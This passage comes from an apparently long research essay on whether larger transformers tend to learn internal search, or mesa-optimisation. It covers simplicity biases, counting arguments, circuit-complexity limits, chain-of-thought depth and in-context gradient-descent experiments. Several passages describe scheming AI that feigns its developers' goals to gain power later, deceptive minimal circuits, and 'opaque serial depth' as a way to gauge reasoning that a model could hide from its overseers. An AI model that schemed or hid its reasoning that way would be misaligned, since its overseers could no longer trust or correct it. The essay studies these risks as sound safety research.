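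John Maxwell, another commenter, thought that "simple" could mean either having a short description or being smooth, so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. A tall square wave has a short description but sudden jumps, while a gently wandering random line is smooth but takes a long list of numbers to describe. Penalising large parameters makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and storing its parameters at lower precision shortens the description without making the network smoother. The case for mesa-optimisers depends on description length, so a training process that favours smoothness might give them no advantage. Maxwell added that even if gradient descent does find compressible functions, those functions may not be optimisers.

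Search seems to be a poor match for smoothness, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Blocking a single square in a maze, for example, can change the entire best route. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that a network's architecture biases it towards a particular level of complexity, which is not always low. Popular components such as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, set it low. One of the paper's measures of complexity is frequency, or how rapidly the output varies with the input, which is close to Maxwell's smoothness. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found several kinds of task on which a bias towards simplicity hurts performance. Networks did better on these tasks with learned replacements for ReLU that favour more complex functions. The bias therefore depends partly on design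 choices, and engineers could change it without changing a network's size.

A search program can also take more bits to describe in a standard transformer than in ordinary code. The code is short because it repeats the same few lines, but each layer of the transformer has its own parameters. A search that repeats a step one after another therefore needs a separate copy of that step in each layer, or group of layers, that carries it out. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 bits in the maze program describe a step that it repeats 100 times. Without a loop, the program takes 9,000 bits plus 100 copies of 1,000, or 109,000. The table of 1,000 routes takes 50,000 bits, less than half as many. Search becomes the shorter solution again only above 2,180 mazes.

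Training also has to find each copy of a repeated step separately, because changing the parameters in one layer does not change them in the next. Attention and MLP blocks apply the same parameters at every position in the text, so doing the same thing to many candidates at once takes few extra parameters, but this doesn't help with steps that depend on one another. A looped transformer avoids much of the problem by reusing its layers, and so does a model that writes out a chain of thought, since each new token passes through the same parameters. If compression is what favours search, reusing parameters probably matters more than having many of them.

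### Are language models past the threshold?

Hubinger applied the claim that larger models are simpler only to models that have reached zero training error. Before that point, he wrote, a larger model can certainly have more essential complexity than a smaller one. Language models probably never reach zero training error, because they are generally trained on an enormous body of text and see much of it only once or a few times.

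Rough arithmetic suggests that language models do not come close to having the capacity to fit their training text perfectly. The Qwen Team trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If each token contained one bit that the model could not work out from general patterns, a perfect fit would take about 4.5 terabytes of storage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the higher of the storage estimates given earlier, the eight-billion-parameter model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that amount.

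Sources disagree about whether modern models are overparametrised, meaning that they have more than enough parameters to fit their data. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes "all modern deep models" as overparametrised, while Wilson writes that large language models in many cases are not. Shah expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", so he thought it mattered little whether larger models are simpler once they are overparametrised. He didn't take underparametrisation as evidence against mesa-optimisation, since people are underparametrised too and, in his view, still count as mesa-optimisers.

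Wilson and Shah seem to be right about pretraining on broad text. This brings back the original tension, because a model too small to store its data is under pressure to compress it, and that pressure eases as the model grows if the amount of data stays fixed. It may not ease much in practice, since developers usually add data as they add parameters. In fine-tuning, however, a large model can easily fit a few thousand examples after several passes, so Hubinger's argument could apply there as he stated it.

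A weaker version of the argument may also hold for pretraining. Wilson's guarantee allows for training error above zero, and researchers have adapted it to language models. He also cites evidence that larger language models have a stronger simplicity bias, generating sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. Later experiments on small transformers have measured a complexity penalty directly. But these results concern the complexity of what a model produces or learns, and a model could produce a simple sequence without searching for it or a complicated one by search.

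### The cost of running a search

A short program can take a very long time to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that bogosort is probably the sorting method with the shortest description. Bogosort shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. A simplicity bias favours bogosort over faster methods with longer descriptions, while a speed bias favours the faster methods.

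Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisation and a penalty on running time to disfavour it. Their conjecture that minimal circuits cannot be mesa-optimisers is an extreme version of the second idea. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops, so each gate runs once per input. If a search repeats a step 100 times, the circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Keeping a circuit small therefore limits computation as well as description length.

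They called the conjecture speculative, and Hubinger has also argued for a conditional claim that counts against it. If search is the simplest way to solve some task, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning that it behaves as intended while pursuing another objective. The conjecture depends on whether search is ever the simplest way. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that it usually isn't on modern tasks and architectures.

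A transformer's forward pass resembles a circuit, but training does not select for the smallest one. Because the amount of computation is fixed, an algorithm gains no advantage by finishing early, and any computation used for search is unavailable for heuristics. The essay compares training to choosing parameters for a machine with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Under these limits, a short description is no advantage in itself. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. If no shortcut exists, search takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and a simplicity bias could lead training to favour it.

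The severity of this constraint depends on how many candidates a search has to consider. The essay uses "search" for algorithms that evaluate very large numbers of candidates, often millions, and doesn't count a person weighing a few dozen as doing much search. In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth defined search as a general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan. Enumerating actions is only the crudest version, and people need few evaluations because they think about subproblems and analogies. On Wentworth's definition, search could require much less computation. But a model that compares fewer alternatives less clearly meets the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser.

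*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) describes the same trade-off in terms borrowed from statistics. A direct optimiser works out the answer to each problem from scratch. An amortised one first learns a mapping from problems to solutions, which takes a lot of computation, and can then answer each new problem with little. A chess program that searches a tree of moves needs only the rules and plenty of computation, whereas an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. Almost all current machine learning is amortised, according to Millidge, and mesa-optimisation would mean that a direct optimiser had developed inside the learned mapping.

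The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation gives a reason to doubt that scale alone leads to search. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised optimiser ends up with the best possible model of the solutions in its data, which may not be the same thing. Making an amortised optimiser larger improves that model, so the training objective doesn't require it to switch to direct optimisation as it grows. It might still switch if solving a problem directly were the best way to predict its solution.

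Millidge thought architecture was the main obstacle, because a fixed-length forward pass without recurrence or branching makes a powerful search hard to implement. He was uncertain about this and allowed that larger networks could change this conclusion. He also distinguished optimisers that run within one forward pass from those that work across several by passing information through the output text. A scratchpad lets a model pass information this way. Many successful systems combine search with amortised guesses that guide it, so better heuristics can reduce the computation that search requires as well as the need for search.

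### Counting solutions

The 2019 argument bases the chance that training finds an optimiser on the number of algorithms a model can represent. Similar reasoning appears in a dispute about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had described a "counting argument" that training should, other things being equal, tend to produce a schemer, because many goals could motivate one and so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise.

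Belrose and Pope used the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that gets the 992 right can give any answers to the rest. Almost every such function is useless on new problems, but the network generalised. If we judged by counting functions, we would also expect larger networks to generalise worse, since they can represent more of these bad functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse. This seems to conflict with the peak in double descent, where error on new data rises with network size before falling again, though they restrict the claim to networks whose starting values and learning rates are adjusted for their width.

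Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. A wider range of possible functions is therefore no better evidence that training will select an optimiser than that it will select a function that fails to generalise.

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and far more of them produce a simple function than a complex one. For example, if a lookup table fills half of a one-megabyte file (eight million bits), the other four million bits can take any values, so 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> files contain the table. A program of 8,000 bits leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so files with the program outnumber files with the table by a factor of 2<sup>3,992,000</sup>.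 A file picked at random from the two groups would almost certainly contain the program.

In this simple picture, making the file larger does not strengthen the preference for short solutions, because each extra bit doubles both groups and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Counting can therefore explain why the preference persists in large models, but not why it would grow.

When a commenter asked why networks with more parameters generalise better, Hubinger suggested that a larger network can represent algorithms that need more computation, so the speed bias has less influence on which algorithm training finds and the simplicity bias has more. If that is right, it is probably the most direct theoretical reason to expect more search in larger models. But the effect depends on how the network grows. Widening a transformer mainly adds parallel computation, so an algorithm that needed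 too many consecutive steps would still be too slow. Adding layers would allow more consecutive steps, but each layer would need its own copy of a repeated step.

Critics in the same discussion rejected the comparison with programs because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than choosing between programs of different lengths. Hubinger was willing to count parameter settings instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it properly. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarises partial evidence that functions with lower Kolmogorov complexity take up more of the parameter space, and calls the results suggestive but not definitive.

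The answer can depend on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is one third if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, one half if one picks its midpoint along a random radius, and one quarter if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the circle. The share of optimisers could likewise differ between functions, programs and parameter settings, and could rise with size on one count while falling on another. Gradient descent directly adjusts parameter settings, but nobody has estimated what share of a transformer's low-loss settings are optimisers, or how that share changes as the network grows.

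## What a transformer can compute in one pass and in writing

Training can only select an algorithm that the network can run. The 2019 argument assumes that a wider range of algorithms contains more optimisers, and theorists have worked out roughly how wide a transformer's range is. A single forward pass can do an enormous amount of work in parallel but few steps in sequence. This rules out some kinds of search but not others, and letting the model write before it answers removes most of the limit.

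### Circuits of fixed depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a simple kind of circuit, made of threshold gates, can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least *k* of them are 1 (or, in another version, at most *k*). For example, one gate can check whether more than half of a million bits are 1.

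The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their size and depth are restricted. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, for example as its square or cube. The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates between input and output, must stay below a fixed limit for inputs of any length. A further condition, uniformity, requires that a single program using very little memory can generate the circuit for every input length, so nobody can build answers into the circuits.

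A transformer fits this description because its number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that its numbers have precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to tell positions in the text apart (17 bits for 128,000 tokens). Attention averages values from all the earlier tokens, and threshold gates can add a long list of such numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each transformer layer can therefore be replaced by a fixed number of layers of gates, and so can the whole stack. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and describe the bound as essentially tight, because transformers whose width may grow polynomially with the input can compute everything in TC<sup>0</sup>.

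The class includes sorting a list, multiplying long numbers, and picking the best of many candidates, provided that each candidate's score takes only a fixed number of steps to compute. With 1,000 candidates, a circuit can make all million pairwise comparisons at once and then output a candidate that no other candidate outscored. The bound therefore doesn't rule out mesa-optimisers, even in the strict sense, but it does limit how many dependent steps a network can take to generate and score its candidates.

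### Tasks that probably lie outside

Most of the known limits depend on unproved separations between complexity classes. Working out what follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true, lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists expect both separations to hold, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it is still open whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals P.

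Planning in its most general form is an exception. The task is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a starting situation to a goal, given what each action requires and changes. Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly, and its exclusion needs no conjecture, because the problem is complete for PSPACE, a class provably larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. But the difficulty comes partly from the extreme length of some plans. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, which nobody would expect a network to plan in one pass.

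A more modest version is more informative about learned search. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to various states with known probabilities, and the planner must choose the actions with the best expected result. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size cannot solve them. They take this as a sign that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much in one forward pass.

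The other unconditional limit concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the entries in each choice and adds up the products. Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened the uniformity condition in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), and the permanent provably lies outside the narrower class that results. But this is a counting problem and has little to do with choosing between plans.

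Two breakthroughs in the autumn of 2026 do not change these limits. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a faster algorithm for satisfiability, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, but the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. None of the limits given here relied on the hypothesis. In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits restricted to addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary circuits could be much more powerful than these, so the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

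These limits all concern exact solutions on inputs of unlimited length. A network of fixed depth may still solve every case that fits in its context, or get most cases right. Counting steps helps show what they mean for a network of realistic size.

### A chain of hashes

A wider layer can do more computations at once, but all of them start from the output of the layer below. If one step needs the result of another, the network can't do both at the same time, however wide it is.

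Consider applying a function *k* times in a row, computing *f*(*x*), then *f*(*f*(*x*)), and so on, where *f* is SHA-256, the hash function from the string game. Nobody knows a way to get the thousandth hash without computing the 999 before it. Even if a network could compute one hash in two layers, which is a generous assumption, a 36-layer network could compute only 18 in a row. Making it wider would let it start from many inputs at once, but it would still stop after 18 hashes of each.

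Extra width can replace sequential steps only if the network tests possible intermediate values in parallel. Suppose that *f* acts on 100 possible values and the network has to apply it five times. The network could go through every possible sequence of the four intermediate values, check all the steps in each sequence at once, and keep the sequence in which every step is correct. There are 100 million such sequences. For ten applications of *f* there are 10<sup>18</sup>, and with 256-bit values there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities for a single intermediate value.

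A planner has the same problem if it must work out each position from the one before. In one pass it could compare many first moves, but its number of layers would limit how far ahead it could look, and some of those layers would also be needed to process the problem and evaluate the results. A larger model that is mainly wider would consider more alternatives without looking much further ahead.

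### A maze in seven rounds

A method called repeated doubling can find a route through a maze in far fewer sequential steps than the ordinary search program described earlier, which may have to visit up to a hundred squares of a ten-by-ten grid one after another. The maze is therefore less like the previous problem than it seems, although each step of a route starts where the last one ended.

The method keeps a table of distances between all pairs of squares. At first, the table contains only the pairs that are one step apart. In each round, the method takes every pair of squares A and B and tries every square M as a possible midpoint. It adds the distance from A to M to the distance from M to B, and keeps the smallest total:

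new distance(A, B) = the smallest value, over all M, of distance(A, M) + distance(M, B)

A square counts as zero steps from itself, so the method never loses a shorter route it has already found. After one round, the table is correct for all routes of up to two steps. This length doubles with each further round, reaching 128 steps after seven rounds, which is enough because no shortest route in the maze is longer than 99 steps. In general, a route of *k* steps takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* rounds, so a million steps would take 20. The best route goes from each square to the neighbour nearest the exit.

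Each round involves a million additions (100 × 100 × 100), none of which depends on another in the same round. Seven million additions is very little compared with the roughly eight billion multiplications an eight-billion-parameter model performs per token. A transformer would also need space to store the 10,000 distances. Because each token in a language model can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, some of that space would have to come after the description of the maze.

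Repeated doubling comes close to search in the strict sense, because it compares routes by length and keeps the shortest. Its criterion is also easier to change than the squared error in the layer that von Oswald and colleagues built. If some squares were muddy and counted as three steps, the same procedure would go around the mud whenever that was quicker.

The shortcut works because the network can calculate what happens from every square at once, including squares it will never visit, so the number of possible states has to be manageable. Doubling would also work for the 100-value function if it came with a list of its outputs. Looking up each output in the same list gives the result of applying the function twice, and repeating this gives the result of applying it four times, then eight. Doubling fails for SHA-256, which has 10<sup>77</sup> values, and for chess, because there are far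 too many values or positions to list. One forward pass is therefore much better suited to searching a small world that the prompt describes in full than a large one that the model has to simulate move by move.

Adding layers also increases the longest route a transformer can follow in one pass far more than the longest chain of hashes it can compute. If a round of doubling takes two layers, as a hash does, then going from 18 layers to 36 increases the longest chain from nine hashes to 18, and the longest route from 512 steps to 262,144.

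### Growing depth and looped layers

A maze with 10,000 squares would need 14 rounds, and no fixed number is enough for mazes of every size. Finding a route can therefore lie outside TC<sup>0</sup> while needing very little extra depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough to check whether two points in a network are connected.

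The same depth is enough to recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect. Tracking five cups while somebody shuffles them is a problem of this type, since the cups have only 120 possible orders. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this tracking problem lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, which is another standard conjecture. A network whose depth grows with the input length can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so 1,000 shuffles become 500, then 250, and only one after ten rounds.

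Looped layers suit these methods because every round repeats the same operation and can use the same parameters. But looping takes a model beyond TC<sup>0</sup> only if the number of loops grows with the length of the input. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice for every input, so in theory it belongs to the same class as an ordinary model with 44 layers.

### What writing adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass can apply all of its layers to a result from the top layer of the previous pass. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. The model writes the value of one gate at a time. Each pass only has to look up the next gate's inputs and combine them, so a fixed number of layers is enough however deep the circuit is.

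Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a long tape. A transformer cannot revise what it has written, so each token instead records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote there. Simulating each step of the machine takes one token.

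What a transformer can compute in writing depends heavily on how many tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal found that writing a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length (about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens) adds little if any power, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey now places such models inside TC<sup>0</sup>. The table shows what transformers can compute when they write more tokens. NL, which lies between NC<sup>1</sup> and P, contains the problems that a computer with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly.

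| Task, for an input of length *n* | Beyond a single pass if | Written steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled cups | TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> | about *n* |
| Checking whether one-way links lead from A to B | TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NL | about *n*² |
| Working out what follows from if–then rules | TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ P | some fixed power of *n* |
| Satisfiability | TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NP | no fixed power of *n*, if P ≠ NP |

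Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if they write a polynomial number of steps, and anything a Turing machine can if the number is unlimited. The proofs that writing adds these abilities often use idealised attention, which divides its weight equally between the best matches and gives none to the rest. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 paper extends the result for unlimited writing to the softmax attention that real models use.

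An earlier result by Feng and colleagues (2023) is closer to search. They showed that a transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve linear equations in modular arithmetic with a polynomial number of written steps, but not in a single pass if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup> (reported in Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*). They also proved that written steps are enough for a class of dynamic-programming algorithms, which solve a large problem by solving smaller ones and reusing the answers. Many such algorithms compare the available options at each stage and keep the best, as repeated doubling does.

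A transformer needs many tokens to gain depth by writing. Merging 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds, but the model writes about 1,000 tokens if it records the order of the cups after each shuffle. An algorithm that takes *n*² steps would fill a 128,000-token context with an input of only about 350 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times was likely to be impractical. Writing doesn't make exhaustive search feasible either. With 30 options per move, there are about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways to play ten moves, so a model that plans in writing still needs heuristics to decide which few to consider.

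### Memory and recurrence

These results bear on the claim in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) that state makes learned optimisers more likely because it gives a model more time to compute. The example given there is a recurrent network.

A transformer can have a large memory without having many sequential steps in which to use it. Its KV cache can hold billions of numbers, but a result computed at layer 30 for one token is available to later tokens only from layer 31 upwards. Reading another 100,000 tokens of prompt therefore adds a lot to what the model has stored without adding layers to process it. In a recurrent network, every token can add a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a recurrent network's serial depth grows roughly with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, whereas a transformer's hardly changes as the text gets longer. This suggests that recurrence,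 more than memory, gives a model the sequential steps it needs to search.

Writing gives a transformer recurrence through a narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits back to the bottom layer. The cache partly makes up for this, because in later passes the higher layers can still read the vectors they computed for earlier tokens. The 2019 claim therefore seems right about models that reason in writing, provided that "state" includes a way to feed results back. Such a model's search would be spread over many passes and partly over the text, so the mesa-optimiser would be the network together with what it writes.

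Writing before answering weakens the connection between a model's size and its ability to search. If the smallest Qwen3 model writes 1,000 tokens, its 28 layers run 1,000 times, which allows a chain of up to 28,000 layers. The 14-billion-parameter model has only 40 layers if it answers in one pass. The larger model would probably do each step better, and its heuristics might make many steps unnecessary. But serial depth now depends much more on how long a model may write than on how large it is.

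### Serial steps without readable text

Written steps also leave a record that people can at least partly inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their depth measure, opaque serial depth, to find out how much a model can do without leaving such a record. It is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points where the model's intermediate results are interpretable. In an ordinary language model, each written token ends one chain and starts another, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass.

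Sheffield and colleagues estimated a version of this measure for open-weight models. It mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, and they expect slow growth to continue if developers keep scaling up standard transformers. A change of architecture could increase the measure far more. In latent reasoning, for example, a model feeds its final vector back to the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. A 36-layer model that did this 1,000 times could run 36,000 layers in sequence without writing any text.

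It can be hard to tell whether a model already does something similar. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a stretch of text and revises it over several passes instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts an upper bound of 608,016 on its opaque serial depth if people cannot interpret the information it passes from one revision to the next. That is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If people can interpret this information, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

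Sheffield and colleagues count a token as a break in the chain if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens represent. They do not judge each case by how readable the text looks, so ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the count, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. Developers can therefore work out the depth before training begins, but the measure can miss a model that has learned to hide its reasoning in ordinary words.

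Both groups measure how many steps an architecture permits, but a model might use only a few of them. A high figure shows that the architecture has room for a long hidden search, but it doesn't show that the model has learned one.

### What a network can run and what training can find

The theorems have the same limitation. To prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal choose its parameters by hand, and they distinguish what a transformer can express from what it can learn. Their proof does not show that gradient descent would reach those parameters from a random start.

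The worked examples suggest that training can reach some searches much more easily than others. A network that has learned two rounds of doubling can solve mazes with routes of up to four steps, and a third round extends this to eight. If the training mazes vary in length, each new round lowers the loss, so the procedure could develop one round at a time. A chain of hashes offers no such path, because a nearly correct hash is no more useful than a guess. Even with doubling, training still has to find the first useful round, and in an ordinary transformer it must learn each later round separately in its own layers.

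Writing may improve learning as well as expressiveness. If the training text includes worked solutions, the model gets feedback on every step and not only on the final answer. Li and colleagues trained transformers on the shuffling problem with the partial results written out, and this greatly improved accuracy, especially in shallow networks. The model also uses the same parameters for each written step, so a step it learns once is available throughout the solution. This reuse remains possible when training rewards only the final answer, but the model no longer gets feedback on each step.

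Merrill and Sabharwal suggested, without evidence, that the limits of parallel computation might make learning easier by leaving training with fewer algorithms to choose from. If so, adding depth would let a model implement more search algorithms but make each one harder for training to find. And even if 36 layers provably have room for a search, training may first find heuristics that fit in the same layers.

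## Experiments in which transformers learn to run an optimisation algorithm

Since 2022, researchers have trained small transformers on artificial problems simple enough that they can work out which algorithm a network has learned. Most of these experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. The input might contain 20 pairs of numbers that follow one hidden rule, then a new number whose partner the network has to predict. Because the parameters stay fixed, the network can only fit the rule during the forward pass. In several of these networks, the computation closely matches the steps of an optimisation algorithm, which makes the networks learned optimisers in the loose sense.

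### One attention layer, one step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out by hand how a single attention layer can take a step of gradient descent. Suppose the hidden rule is a line through the origin, y = wx, and the input contains N examples. The squared-error loss, and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to w, are

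L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The layer receives each example as one token (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) and the new input as a final token (x, 0). It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that normally turns matches into positive weights adding up to one. If the starting weight is zero, the parameters need to do three things:

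- The key of each example and the query of each token are its x, so the match between two tokens is the product of their x values.
- The value of each example is its error under the starting weight, 0 − y<sub>i</sub>.
- The layer adds up the values in proportion to the matches, multiplies the total by η/N and adds the result to the token's second entry.

The second entry of the new token becomes −(η/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x, which is −Δw·x. Flipping the sign gives a line's prediction after one step of gradient descent.

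Suppose the examples are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on y = 2x, the new input is 3, and η = 0.2. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. In the attention layer, the new token matches the two examples with strengths 3 and 6, and their values are −2 and −4. The layer multiplies each strength by its value, adds the results to get −6 − 24 = −30, and scales this by 0.1 to get −3. Flipping the sign gives 3, the same prediction as gradient descent.

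The layer also changes the labels of the examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain when w is 1. A second identical layer uses these errors to move the prediction to 4.5, and a third moves it to 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6. The network records its progress in the remaining errors and never stores w itself.

Training finds this solution. von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and inputs of ten numbers each, using a new rule for every problem so that memorising rules would not help. The trained layer did exactly as well as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After correcting for scale, they could average its parameters with the hand-built ones without any loss of accuracy. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained and hand-built layers deteriorated in the same way. *One Step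 of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by showing that, for standard linear regression data, no other setting of such a layer achieves a lower training loss.

### Deeper networks and faster algorithms

Trained networks with several linear attention layers outperform plain gradient descent run for one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, so that the loss curves more evenly in all directions. Uneven curvature slows plain gradient descent because a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the shallowest one. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune the learning rate and the strength of the transformation separately for each layer. Averaging the trained parameters with the hand-built ones increased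 the error here, so the evidence for this exact algorithm is weaker than in the single-layer case.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) varied the depth of ordinary transformers from 1 to 16 layers. They compared the networks' predictions with those of standard methods when there were too few examples to determine the rule, because the methods then give different answers. The one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Those with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. To get close to ridge regression, networks also needed a width of at least 16 for eight-number inputs and 32 for sixteen-number inputs.

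The researchers call these shifts "algorithmic phase transitions", but predictions alone cannot show that the algorithm changed. In the two-point example, ridge regression gives w = 10/(5 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, w is 1, the same as after one step of gradient descent. Least squares gives w = 2, which gradient descent approaches with more steps. A deeper network could therefore go from resembling ridge regression to resembling least squares by running more steps of gradient descent.

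Evidence from inside the network is more informative than its outputs alone. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small network to read the transformer's activations. The small network could recover the sum of the products x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> by about the seventh layer and the fitted weights by about the twelfth, the same order in which standard methods would compute them.

Gradient descent may be too slow to explain the deeper networks. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) retrained the output stage at each layer of a 12-layer transformer to measure how good its prediction was at that point. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three iterations of a variant of Newton's method. Some single layers improved it as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

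Newton's method is faster because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the two-point example, the best weight is Σxy/Σx² = 10/5, so the hard part is dividing by S = 5. The iterative version finds 1/S using only multiplication and subtraction, by repeatedly replacing an estimate M with 2M − M·S·M. In the table, both methods start at a weight of 1, which corresponds to M = 0.1.

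| Step | Weight from gradient descent | Weight from Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the relative error. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to get as close as Newton's method does in five. The gap widens when the data vary much more in some directions than others. With a hundredfold difference in variance, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, but the 12-layer transformer still did as well as 21 Newton iterations.

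Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run *k* Newton iterations in *k* + 8 layers. Their trained network completed about three iterations per layer, so it wasn't following that construction exactly, and they claim only that it approximates some method of this type. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method, which narrows the dispute with the gradient descent account. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, extended the constructions to logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes.

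For the capacity argument, these experiments provide more evidence about how well a network optimises than about whether it does. The clearest learned optimiser is the smallest, a single linear attention layer. Adding layers allows more optimisation steps or a faster method. The network must be wide enough to hold the problem, but its capacity to store facts hardly matters because every problem is new.

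### Learning to optimise by predicting the next item

Training a network on regression problems comes close to explicitly teaching it a regression algorithm. In the less direct next-item experiments of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues gave each sequence its own randomly chosen matrix, so the network had to infer how one item led to the next.

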